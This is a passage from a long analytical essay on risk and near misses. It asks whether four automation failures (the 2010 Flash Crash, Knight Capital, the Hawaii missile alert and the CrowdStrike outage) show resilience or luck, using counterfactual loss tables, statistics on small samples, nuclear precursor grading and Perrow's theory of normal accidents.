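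Cliff and Northrop also describe a smaller kind of luck that doesn't depend on imagining a different history. In many cases, whether a trader ended the day richer or poorer was "not much more than a lottery". Officials chose the threshold for cancelling share trades after the trades had been made, and nobody had the power to cancel currency trades.

### Downward counterfactuals

Insurers have a more systematic way to ask how much worse an event could have been. Psychologists call a thought about how the past might have gone worse a *downward counterfactual*. People think far more often about how it might have gone better. Gordon Woo, who works for the risk-modelling company RMS, turned downward counterfactuals into a method.

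In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, Woo asks what change might have pushed the system towards disaster in a past event, and how likely that change was. Analysts record the answers in a table of alternative losses, each with a probability. They start with what happened and look for a change that would have made the loss slightly larger, then for a further change that would have made it larger again, until nobody can think of another plausible one. Woo (2018), in slides with the same title, uses steps of 5%. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* recommends doing this in a group, with each analyst suggesting a change in turn, because some people are much better than others at imagining disasters.

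Woo's slides include this example of a finished table:

| Alternative loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.36 |
| $1 billion | 0.40 |
| $5 billion | 0.18 |
| $10 billion | 0.05 |
| $15 billion | 0.01 |
| $20 billion | 0.00 |

The average loss, weighted by probability, is $1.95 billion. Suppose the real event cost $1 billion. That was the most likely single result, and the chance of a loss no bigger was 76%, but there was also a 24% chance of losing at least five times as much. An insurer that based its prices only on the real loss would charge too little.

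The method works best when the changed detail follows a known pattern. In February 2013 a storm surge of about four feet reached Boston at low tide. Because tides are predictable and the storm did not depend on them, Lloyd's could estimate about a one-in-six chance that the surge would have arrived at high tide and caused a once-in-a-century flood.

The role of luck is harder to estimate in computer failures. On 12 May 2017 a ransomware attack, which locks files and demands payment, spread around the world through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Lloyd's thinks the losses would have been far greater if the attackers had struck before the fix, or if somebody had not accidentally found a way to switch the attack off. It gives no probability for either scenario, and the timing of attacks can't be predicted the way tides can.

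There is some evidence that near misses warn of real disasters. In September 2004, forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25% chance of hitting New Orleans as an extreme storm. The storm turned away, but Hurricane Katrina devastated the city a year later. New York narrowly escaped serious flooding in 2011 and suffered it in 2012. However, Lloyd's picked these examples knowing that disaster had followed, and a fair test would also count near misses that were not followed by disaster.

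Insurers have begun to apply the method to computer failures because they have few past losses to learn from. Gallagher Re's *A history of near misses* gives this lack of data as a reason the method suits cyber risk, and CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* recommends the method for that outage.

### Changing one detail in the other three cases

Investors rescued Knight Capital with $400 million they put together in a few days, but they could easily have decided against it. Knight would then probably have gone bankrupt. It had already sold the unwanted shares, and its clients had begun sending orders elsewhere, so its owners, staff and lenders would have suffered most, and the rest of the market would probably have carried on. Bankruptcy was therefore very close to what happened, and would have been only moderately worse.

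Knight's mistaken trades would have been more dangerous if they had all been purchases. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion, so a general fall in prices would have caused losses on the shares it bought and gains on those it sold. If all share prices had fallen 5% before Knight could trade out, the fall would have cost it less than $20 million overall. If the router had bought all $6.65 billion, the same fall would have cost over $330 million, on top of what Knight lost anyway. The trades nearly balanced because the customers' orders happened to include similar amounts of buying and selling. That is normal on a calm day like 1 August 2012, but in a panic most customers want to sell.

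Hawaii's false missile alert went out on a Saturday morning. North Korea had tested long-range missiles during 2017, so the warning was believable, but North Korea and the United States were not in an open confrontation that day. During a military crisis, more people would have believed the alert and fewer would have trusted the correction. Some would probably have died in accidents while trying to escape.

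War is a much graver possibility, but a more remote one. US commanders have their own satellites and radars, which would have shown no missile, so they would not have had to rely on a state agency's text message. A hostile government might have seen Americans sheltering and concluded that the United States was about to attack, but it would have had to make several more mistakes before anyone fired.

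The alert began as a missile drill, and agencies probably hold more such drills when they fear an attack. The error was therefore more likely to happen at a tense time than at a randomly chosen one, so a crisis is a more natural alternative scenario than it first appears.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file just after midnight in New York, which was early afternoon in Sydney. Computers that were switched off for the whole 78 minutes before the company withdrew the file never received it. If CrowdStrike had released it at eleven in the morning New York time, many more American office computers would have been on, and American hospitals would have been treating more patients. Australian offices would have been closed, so some of the harm would have moved from Australia to the United States without adding to the total. CrowdStrike's engineers would also have been at work, with thousands of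 American customers calling them, and might have withdrawn the file sooner.

CrowdStrike tracks how many of its sensors are online, so it could estimate how many machines a daytime release would have reached. Without those numbers, it looks likely that a daytime release would have been worse for the United States, but uncertain whether it would have been worse for the world as a whole.

Insured losses depended heavily on how quickly the fix came. Many policies pay for interrupted business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. Guy Carpenter, in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), found that the fix came early enough to give many organisations a chance to recover within that time, and put the likely insured loss at between $300 million and $1 billion. If the fix had come a day later, many more firms could have claimed. However, Gorelick (2024) reported CyberCube's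 view that the outage was far less destructive than the events for which leading insurers hold capital.

Technicians could repair a machine crashed by the 2024 CrowdStrike update by deleting one file, because the machine's data was usually intact. If the update had erased or scrambled data on the 8.5 million machines it crashed, organisations would have had to restore everything from whatever backups they had. Some came close to this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What we can learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage* mentions numerous accounts of failed recoveries and corrupted backups.

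Even so, this alternative needs a bigger change than a different release time. The faulty sensor read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Destroying data on this scale would have required a different kind of fault, one that wrote or deleted something, or an attacker who tampered with the update. Tampering is a serious possibility. Mago (2024), in *Navigating the recent CrowdStrike update crisis*, compared the outage to a supply-chain attack, in which criminals or spies hide harmful code in a trusted company's software. The outage showed how far and how fast such code could spread, but not how likely an attacker is to get it into the update.

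### Worse pasts are easy to invent

With enough hypothetical changes, any event can end in disaster. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* illustrates this with a crash in October 1999, when an EgyptAir pilot deliberately flew an airliner into the Atlantic after leaving New York. The paper makes three small changes. In the first, the plane hits fishing boats near the coast. In the second, it comes down on a part of New York City. In the third, the pilot turns back and flies into a Manhattan skyscraper, which resembles the attacks of 11 September 2001.

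But somebody who knows about those attacks can choose the changes that lead there. An analyst in 1999 would have faced thousands of other paths, most of them leading to disasters that never came. (The idea was not unthinkable, however. According to an aide, Osama bin Laden had it himself when he heard about the crash.)

Defenders of the method reply that it starts from real events, which *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* offers as the safeguard against excessive speculation. This is only a partial safeguard, because starting from a real event does not limit how many changes come afterwards, whereas probabilities do. If a disaster needed four independent changes, each with a one in four chance, the whole sequence had a one in 256 chance. Alternatives that need only one change, such as a different hour, therefore deserve the most attention.

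Changing only the hour of a disaster can put some people in danger and spare others. An earthquake killed 308 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila at 3:32 am on 6 April 2009. The same paper suggests that several times as many might have died eight hours later, when the damaged city centre would have been full of visitors. But an earthquake at night also catches residents asleep at home, and many of them would have been elsewhere by late morning.

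The timing of the four automation failures was also partly unfavourable. Hawaii's drill was during a change of shift, when the day supervisor was not in the room. Knight's router went wrong when the market opened, so it had customers' orders to act on immediately. CrowdStrike's update went out on a Friday in July, in the summer travel season. The Society of Actuaries notes in *CrowdStrike Disruption* that Delta was still cancelling flights five days later. The Flash Crash happened when investors were already nervous. A defender of resilience can fairly say that these systems recovered despite some bad timing.

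Not all of this timing was luck. Hawaii's night supervisor chose to hold the drill during the change of shift, and the confusion helped cause the error. Knight's fault appeared when the market opened because the new trading programme began then. In both cases the cause of the error also set its timing, so the timing was neither good nor bad luck. CrowdStrike's timing was closer to chance, since the company often sent out such files and the faulty one could have gone out on another day. A Friday was bad for airlines, but it gave many offices a weekend to repair their computers.

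This is a problem for the argument from timing, which is strongest where the change is easy to imagine but unlikely, as with a Flash Crash at the closing bell. Where the change was quite likely, as with Knight's rescue falling through, the result would have harmed fewer people.

### Luck and control in nuclear history

Scholars of nuclear weapons have debated a similar question for decades. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. One explanation, from high-reliability theory, is that well-trained organisations with plenty of redundancy kept the weapons safe.

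The political scientist Scott Sagan tested that explanation in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false warnings in the US nuclear forces. He found many more close calls than the safety record suggested, and some arose from the safeguards themselves. One resembles the Hawaii alert but happened at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, in October 1962. American radar operators reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape of a simulated attack had been running just as a satellite came into view, and the operators confused the two. Officers learned that the warning was false when nothing exploded at the predicted time.

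Believers in high reliability can answer that the officers waited, as a careful organisation should, and that the system worked. Sagan replies that a good record can hide a great deal of danger, and that organisations have strong reasons to describe their near misses as successes.

Benoît Pelopidas, who also studies nuclear history, goes further in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), arguing that officials and scholars overestimate how well governments can manage nuclear crises because they credit good management for crises that ended peacefully. Sometimes the peaceful ending depended on things nobody controlled. People who mistake luck for control will take greater risks in the next crisis.

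Companies make the same mistake. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* describes how the California utility PG&E escaped blame for the Tubbs Fire, which killed 22 people in 2017, although officials held it responsible for smaller fires that started the same night. PG&E did not overhaul the maintenance of its power lines, and in 2018 one of them started the Camp Fire, which killed 85. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when test data cost it nearly $7.5 million. It corrected the system responsible but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and the router failed ten months later.

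## How much four recoveries can prove

The arguments for resilience and for luck both assume that the outcomes of the four failures are informative. A third view is that they prove very little, because there are only four and whoever grouped them already knew how they had ended. Someone can hold this view without thinking the systems are fragile. The objection is that counting recoveries cannot settle the question, and that better evidence has to come from other failures or from examining these four more closely.

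### Four trials without a disaster

This calculation counts all four failures as recoveries, although Knight's shareholders might call Knight's a disaster. If every failure ends in either recovery or disaster, with the same unknown chance of disaster, *p*, and no outcome affects another, the chance of four recoveries in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴.

Statisticians usually set the upper bound on *p*, the chance that such an error ends in disaster, at the value where the observed result would still happen 5% of the time. Here (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Hardly anybody thinks the true number is that high, but four recoveries on their own do not rule out anything below it.

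The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule in the eighteenth century for making a single best guess. It starts by treating every value of *p* as equally likely. After *s* disasters in *n* trials, the chance of disaster on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 1/6 after four recoveries. Much of that 1/6 comes from the starting assumption, since the rule gives 1/2 before any trials.

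Both numbers fall as clean trials accumulate, but slowly:

| Trials, all ending in recovery | 95% upper bound on the chance of disaster | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 30 | 10% | 3% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

The four failures occurred over 14 years. At that rate, collecting 299 would take about a thousand years, and the systems would have been replaced by then.

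Even the 53% upper bound is generous, because it depends on counting a futures market, a broker, an alert agency and a security company as four trials of the same thing. The differences between the failures, which defenders of resilience stress, make them harder to combine. Each system on its own has only one recovery, which gives an upper bound of 95%.

Space engineers have worked with a record almost as short. They wanted to know how likely the ATV, a European cargo ship that supplied the International Space Station, was to explode as it burned up in the atmosphere. All five ATVs re-entered without exploding. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) combines this record with experts' judgements about each possible cause and still estimates a 10% chance of an explosion, with a 95% interval from 2% to 25%. The five re-entries alone would give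 an upper bound of 45%, so the experts' judgements narrowed the range considerably.

The four recoveries seem more useful for choosing between two specific claims. Suppose a defender of resilience thinks that connected systems contain 99% of such errors, while a critic thinks they contain 70%. The chance of four recoveries is 96% (0.99⁴) if the defender is right and 24% (0.70⁴) if the critic is right. The evidence therefore favours the defender by about 4 to 1, and someone who first thought the two claims equally likely should now give the defender's claim an 80% chance.

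That is some evidence for the defender, but its strength depends on the critic having claimed a low recovery rate. If the critic had said 95%, the four recoveries would favour the defender's 99% by only 1.2 to 1. That difference matters a great deal in practice, because a 95% recovery rate means five times as many disasters.

### How somebody chose the four cases

The 4 to 1 figure also holds only if the four failures are a fair sample of all such failures. If somebody picked them because they ended well, which is called *selection on the outcome*, the endings are useless as evidence. Similarly, interviews with retired bomb-disposal officers cannot show how many die at work, because only survivors can be interviewed.

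If only failures that ended in recovery can get on the list, any four cases on it will be recoveries, whether the systems contain 99% of errors or 70%. The evidence then favours neither claim, and the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

Selection can also be partial. Suppose the people who compile such lists are half as likely to include a given disaster as a given recovery. If the systems contain 70% of errors, about 82% of the failures on the list will be recoveries, and four listed failures will all be recoveries 46% of the time. The evidence then favours the defender by about 2 to 1.

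Defenders of resilience can argue the reverse. Disasters are more memorable than recoveries, so a list of famous failures should include too many disasters. If a disaster were five times as likely as a recovery to make the list, four recoveries out of four would favour the defenders' view by 80 to 1.

This reply works well for a list of the best-known failures of any kind, but poorly for a list of failures that spread fast *and then stopped*, which is what people usually say these four have in common. Looking at a wider set of failures can show whether equally famous disasters are missing from the list.

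Selection affects the details of each case too. The futures pause worked on 6 May 2010, but if it had failed and the market had collapsed, the Flash Crash would not be on a list of recoveries. We can therefore learn little about the pause's reliability from one success in a case chosen for its ending. The pauses in the autumn of 2008 are better evidence, because nobody chose them based on how 6 May turned out.

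The argument for luck has a related weakness. If circumstances affect outcomes at all, forgiving ones will be more common among errors that ended well than among errors in general. Even if the Flash Crash came at a convenient hour, that does not show that most errors do.

With enough results, researchers can measure how much luck contributes. *The fair reward problem* (Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels, 2019) describes a scale from pure luck to pure skill, with roulette at one end and chess at the other. An activity's place on the scale depends on how much its results vary compared with how much they would vary by chance alone. This comparison needs many results that differ from one another, but the four systems have only one recovery each, so there is no variation to measure.

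### Why a near miss is both good and bad news

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not. Two things determine how often disasters happen:

disaster rate = error rate × chance that an error is not contained

A near miss suggests that errors may be more common than people thought, which raises the estimated disaster rate. But somebody or something contained the error, so containment may also be more dependable than they thought, which lowers the estimate. The event alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

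Risk analysts have known this for decades. A committee report in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) calls such events "inherently ambiguous", citing Bier and Mosleh (1990). Kaplan (1990) took a Bayesian approach to near misses on the Space Shuttle, starting with an explicit belief and revising it by a fixed rule as evidence arrived.

The following illustration uses the same approach with invented starting beliefs. Two people each begin as if they had seen one serious error in ten years, so they expect 0.1 errors a year. In statistical notation this belief is Gamma(1, 10 years). They disagree about containment:

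- The doubter knows nothing about it and thinks any chance of failure as likely as any other. This belief is Beta(1, 1), and the average chance of failure is 1/2.
- The believer trusts the barriers, as if 99 out of 100 earlier errors had been contained. This belief is Beta(1, 99), and the average chance of failure is 1/100.

Both then learn of four errors in the 14 years from 2010 to 2024, all contained. They update their beliefs by adding the new counts to the old ones, which gives the equivalent of five errors in 24 years, or 0.208 a year. The doubter's estimate of the chance that containment fails drops from 1/2 to 1/6, and the believer's from 1/100 to 1/104.

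| | Doubter, before | Doubter, after | Believer, before | Believer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors a year | 0.100 | 0.208 | 0.100 | 0.208 |
| Chance an error is not contained | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 |
| Disasters a year | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The four near misses should reassure the doubter, who now expects a disaster about every 29 years instead of every 20, but worry the believer, who now expects one about every 500 years instead of every 1,000. The believer already trusted the barriers and learned almost nothing from seeing them hold, but did learn that they have to hold twice as often as expected. With starting beliefs of this form, anyone who initially put the chance of containment failing below about 27% should come away more worried.

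So people who already believed in resilience have the least reason to take comfort from the four recoveries. Their only reply is that they expected this many errors all along, and their argument does start by accepting that errors are inevitable. If the four errors were no surprise, they aren't bad news and the recoveries are still good news, but the recoveries only move the believers' estimate from 1/100 to 1/104.

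If somebody instead chose the cases because they ended in recovery, the recoveries don't count as evidence, but the errors still happened. The doubter's estimate then rises to about 0.10 disasters a year and the believer's to about 0.002.

These numbers illustrate how two reasonable people can look at the same four events and correctly revise their estimates in opposite directions. They don't measure the real systems. The two people's estimates still differ by a factor of 17, down from 50. To agree, they would need a better basis for estimating the chance that containment fails than a guess or a count of how events ended.

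### How the US nuclear regulator grades near misses

Nuclear engineers faced this problem early, because they could not wait for enough reactor accidents to accumulate. In the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme that studies *precursors* (Sattison, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, 2004). The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) defines a precursor as an event that would have led to serious harm if a small set of behaviours or conditions had been slightly different.

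The programme starts from a nearly complete record. By law, every commercial nuclear plant must report any failure or weakening of a safety function, however it ended. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute", because the NRC has resident inspectors at each plant and penalties can be severe. The outcome of a failure therefore has little effect on whether it enters the record.

In the process described in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a first screening removes about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the particular plant, which contains the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and a probability for each step. They change the model to match the event and calculate how likely core damage was from that point. They also consider whether the crew could have repaired or worked around the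 failures, test how much the answer depends on uncertain assumptions, and send the result to other reviewers and to the plant's operator.

The main result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. Analysts treat equipment that failed as failed, but they assign equipment that worked its ordinary chance of failing, because it might not have worked. The fact that the plant avoided core damage therefore doesn't lower the probability. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes the result as an estimate of the defence that remained.

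Sometimes inspectors find that a safety pump has been broken for months without incident. Analysts then calculate how much the broken pump raised the probability of core damage over that time. If the rate of core damage is *f* per year, the probability over *T* years is 1 − e^(−*fT*). Suppose a broken pump raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000 and stayed broken for three months. The probability of core damage over those months rose from 2.5 in a million to 12.5 in a million, an increase of 10 in a million.

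The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, so the invented pump example would qualify. The threshold can be higher for reactor shutdowns, to exclude routine ones. If the result is at least one in a thousand, the NRC calls the event a "significant" precursor and reports it to Congress.

On 22 March 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks in the seal around some cables. The candle started a fire that burned through cables controlling two reactors. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and its operators could no longer monitor the core's power. They shut the reactor down by hand and lowered the pressure through relief valves. They kept the core covered with pumps outside the emergency system, and it was not damaged.

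To grade this event, analysts treat the emergency cooling systems as failed and estimate how likely the remaining valves, pumps and people were to fail too. The NRC puts that probability at 0.4, which is 400 times the threshold for a significant precursor. With so little protection left, the same fire might have damaged the core four times in ten, although the actual outcome can reasonably be credited to skilled operators and spare equipment.

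With this kind of grade, resilience versus luck becomes a matter of degree. A good ending was lucky at 0.4 but nearly certain at one in a million, where the plant's defences deserve the credit. Sornette and his colleagues similarly propose judging performance by the raw outcome, by the outcome adjusted for risk, and by how well a system could adapt to new circumstances. Counting recoveries uses only the raw outcome. The NRC's grade is closer to an adjusted outcome, and it is of little use for judging how a plant would handle something its designers never imagined.

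Analysts can also use precursors to estimate how often to expect disasters. Sattison reports that for the years 1969 to 1979, analysts examined about 19,400 reports and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated the rate of severe core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor per year, or one for every 430 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 1.6 in 10,000, about a fourteenth as high. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable and better protected plants, but warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's results, because its models and its rules for choosing events changed so often.

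A near miss can have a modest grade and still be an important warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signals for a while before they recovered. The NRC later graded the event at one in a thousand. The plant's managers learned from it but did not tell other companies. Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators were also confused, and part of the core melted. The example shows that an organisation can contain an error well while others remain just as exposed to it. It does not show that most events graded at one in a thousand lead to a disaster elsewhere, because the National Academy of Engineering's committee chose it knowing what came next.

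### What it would take to grade the four failures

Other industries can use the method. Maggio, Groen and colleagues adapted it for the Space Shuttle in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, to connect NASA's risk models with the faults engineers were finding on real spacecraft. To apply it to the four automation failures, analysts would first have to agree on what counts as a disaster. Nuclear engineers use core damage, which is physical and fairly easy to recognise, but a market, an alert network and a security company have no shared equivalent.

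The table shows one way to begin. Its definitions of disaster are suggestions, and its barriers are the ones people had built or improvised in each case.

| Case | Possible definition of disaster | Count as failed | Give its ordinary chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | A lasting fall that spreads to other countries' markets | New York Stock Exchange trading halts | Futures pause; market-wide halt |
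| Knight Capital | Knight defaults and brings down other firms | E-mail warnings; account limit | Trading pauses; Knight's capital; rescue by investors |
| Hawaii alert | Deaths during the panic, or a military response | Confirmation prompt | Both corrections; military satellites and radar |
| CrowdStrike | Many deaths in hospitals, or permanent loss of data | Release tests; file checker | Withdrawal of the file; repair by hand; backups |

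The right-hand column needs numbers. Companies' own restoration tests could show how often backups work, but the chance that investors rescue a failing broker within days is much harder to estimate, because so few brokers have been in that position.

One path from the Flash Crash to a worldwide collapse shows how such a calculation would go. A rough estimate put the chance that the New York market would have closed during the worst few minutes at about 1%. If one such close in ten led to a worldwide collapse, this path alone would have a probability of one in a thousand. That equals the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor, though a worldwide market collapse and a damaged reactor are very different harms. The one-in-ten figure is invented. Using one in a hundred instead would make the result ten times smaller, and nobody has a model of world markets good enough to choose between the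 two figures.

The model would also have to allow for barriers that fail together, as CrowdStrike's tests did. A model built in early July 2024 would probably have counted those tests as separate barriers and produced a reassuring result. According to the National Academy of Engineering's committee, precursors help find such mistakes, because failures with a shared cause occur together more often than the model predicts.

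Analysts would also need a fuller record that includes contained errors that never made the news. Voluntary reports help, but their numbers are hard to interpret. *Understanding Accident Precursors* (Tamuz, 2004) examines a US system that invites pilots and air traffic controllers to report dangerous incidents in confidence. Pilots who report a possible violation get some protection from punishment, and some seem to file reports mainly for that reason. Tamuz concludes that changes in the number of reports do not reliably show whether flying has become more or less safe.

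The same system shows that collecting reports of near misses is not enough to prevent accidents. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. The information did not reach the right officials at the aviation regulator, who acted only after several accidents.

A record of this kind would be useful even without a complete model. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, used simulations to compare several formulas that estimate how often accidents happen from counts of near misses, which are far more common. To build such a record for computer failures on the scale of these four, a regulator would have to require companies to report the errors they managed to contain, as the NRC does with nuclear plants.

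### The same event, described in two ways

Without a grade, people judge a near miss by its outcome, so it looks like a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager whose mission had escaped failure by chance about as highly as the one whose mission had succeeded, and rated both quite differently from the one whose mission had failed.

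In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about how often failures happened, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt the danger was smaller and chose the riskier option more often.

Experts make this mistake too. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin studied decisions about flood insurance and evacuation in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011). According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, professional risk experts and members of the public both took fewer precautions after a near miss.

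How a near miss is described can reverse this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this for household hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern held for people with different amounts of real expertise.

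The researchers call the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", but the difference lies mostly in how people interpret the event. In *Close encounters*, Dillon writes that every near miss has some "plasticity in interpretation". People can take a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city as evidence that the threat was serious or that it was nothing to worry about. In *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) went on to study what leads people to each interpretation and how it affects their preparations for later hazards.

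Finding a near miss reassuring is sometimes reasonable. The doubter in the illustration above had no idea how often containment fails, and was right to worry less after four recoveries. But participants who already had the failure statistics were closer to the believer, who learned very little from a good outcome. Dillon doubts that people revise their estimates this way at all. She thinks a near miss changes how dangerous the consequences feel, not how likely people think they are.

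Behaviour outside the laboratory may be less easily swayed. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina fled from Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted journey played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to leave. This is mildly encouraging for Hawaii, where officials feared that a false alarm would lead people to ignore the next warning. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Bertha was a real storm that struck elsewhere, while the missile in Hawaii's alert never existed.

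The four automation failures are easy to describe either way. One accurate description of the CrowdStrike failure is that the number of sensors online was almost back to normal within ten days of the update. Another is that one untested value in a small file crashed millions of machines. If the experiments are a good guide, managers who hear only the first description will spend less on staged rollouts and backups than managers who hear the second.

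Foam often broke off the Space Shuttle's fuel tank during launch, and cameras recorded it striking the spacecraft on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Engineers inspected the shuttle carefully after a bad strike in December 1988, but as more shuttles returned safely, NASA's engineers and managers came to see the strikes as unlikely to endanger a crew, or as an acceptable risk. In 1993 two risk analysts, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, studied the possible damage and found the danger high enough to deserve attention. In early 2003 a piece of foam pierced the left wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Even sixty harmless strikes in a row would only have put an upper bound of almost 5% on the chance that the next one would destroy the spacecraft.

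## How tightly coupled the affected systems were

How tightly a system's parts are connected is better evidence of how the next error will spread than a count of recoveries, which is weak evidence. If the four errors happened to strike systems with loosely connected parts, they would probably have stayed small whatever anyone did, and we shouldn't expect tightly connected systems to do as well. If the connections were tight, something else must have limited the damage.

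### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The usual way to describe such connections comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, *Accidents, Normal*, sets out two properties of a system.

*Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot quickly understand. Chemical plants have it because they use waste heat from one stage to warm another. An assembly line lacks it because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one near the end.

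A system is *tightly coupled* when there is so little slack between its parts that a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Even a simple system, such as a dam, can be tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can take over a class and a dean can retract a mistaken decision.

Perrow thinks systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are dangerous. In a complex system, several small failures can interact in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they work out what is happening. He calls this a *normal accident*. It may be rare, but no amount of care can rule it out. At Three Mile Island, staff could easily have handled any of the four failures separately.

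Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for accidents in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. Avoidable accidents are far more common, and he counts the Chernobyl explosion among them. By that standard, the Flash Crash is the only clear normal accident of the four. Knight skipped a review, Hawaii's agency let one person send an alert, and CrowdStrike released its file to everyone at once. Writing for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, the engineer Laura Nolan didn't say which kind the CrowdStrike outage was, but she thought many software outages could be prevented with enough investment and good management. Coupling matters for both kinds of accident because it affects how far even an avoidable mistake spreads.

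Perrow's explanation of why catastrophes are rare supports the view that recoveries show luck. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US government later counted 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential in the United States over twenty years. Perrow argues that none led to a similar disaster because a catastrophe also needs the right wind, a crowd nearby and no warning.

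Loose coupling also weakens the case for resilience based on high-reliability organisations. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the connections, dividing the sky into sectors and limiting handovers between them. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. These organisations' good records therefore fit Perrow's theory and offer little guidance on running a tightly coupled system safely.

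Dulac and colleagues still find Perrow too pessimistic. They say he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity, while engineers can also simplify a design or loosen its connections. Perrow's entry also recommends loosening connections, so the disagreement is mainly about how often people will accept the resulting loss of efficiency.

### The four cases on Perrow's criteria

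By Perrow's criteria, a system is tightly coupled if its processes cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. Its only buffers and substitutes are the ones designers built in, whereas people running a loosely coupled system can find additional buffers and substitutes when they need them.

| Criterion | Flash Crash | Knight Capital | Hawaii alert | CrowdStrike |
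|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the next step wait? | Tight: programs reacted within milliseconds, until the futures pause | Tight: the router sent orders continuously | Tight: phones and most broadcasters relayed the alert within seconds | Tight: customers could not postpone the file |
| Could the order of steps change? | Mixed: trades can happen in any order, but programs responded to each price automatically | Tight: orders went from the router to the exchanges with no limit that could block them | Tight: the alert went straight from one employee to the public | Tight: the sensor started early, often before a machine could download the corrected file |
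| Was there another method? | Mixed: traders could use other exchanges, but the extra orders overwhelmed Nasdaq | Loose: clients could use other brokers | Loose: the agency could post on social media | Mixed: some organisations worked on paper, others stopped |
| Was there slack? | Tight: few buyers remained | Mixed: Knight's capital covered the loss, but barely | Tight: no second person and no prepared correction | Mixed: the number of technicians limited repairs |
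| Could people improvise buffers and substitutes? | Mixed: buyers returned, but only after a designed pause | Loose: investors found $400 million within days | Loose: staff wrote a correction, though it took 38 minutes | Loose: technicians deleted the file by hand |

These scores are judgements, and Perrow gives no scale for adding them up. All four systems scored as tightly coupled in the first row, and nearly all did in the second, so the errors spread before people could act. Most of the loose scores are in the third and fifth rows, which describe how people worked around the damage and repaired it.

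The scores also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Knight's router was tightly coupled to the exchanges, but Knight was one of many brokers, and its clients could replace it within the hour. Hawaii's alert reached phones across the state but was not connected to any weapon.

The computers in the CrowdStrike outage failed together because they all depended on the same supplier. According to USENIX's article, if all the hospitals in a region use the same software, none of them can take its neighbours' patients when that software fails. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, blame market incentives, because spare capacity and slow, careful releases cost both CrowdStrike and its customers money in the short term.

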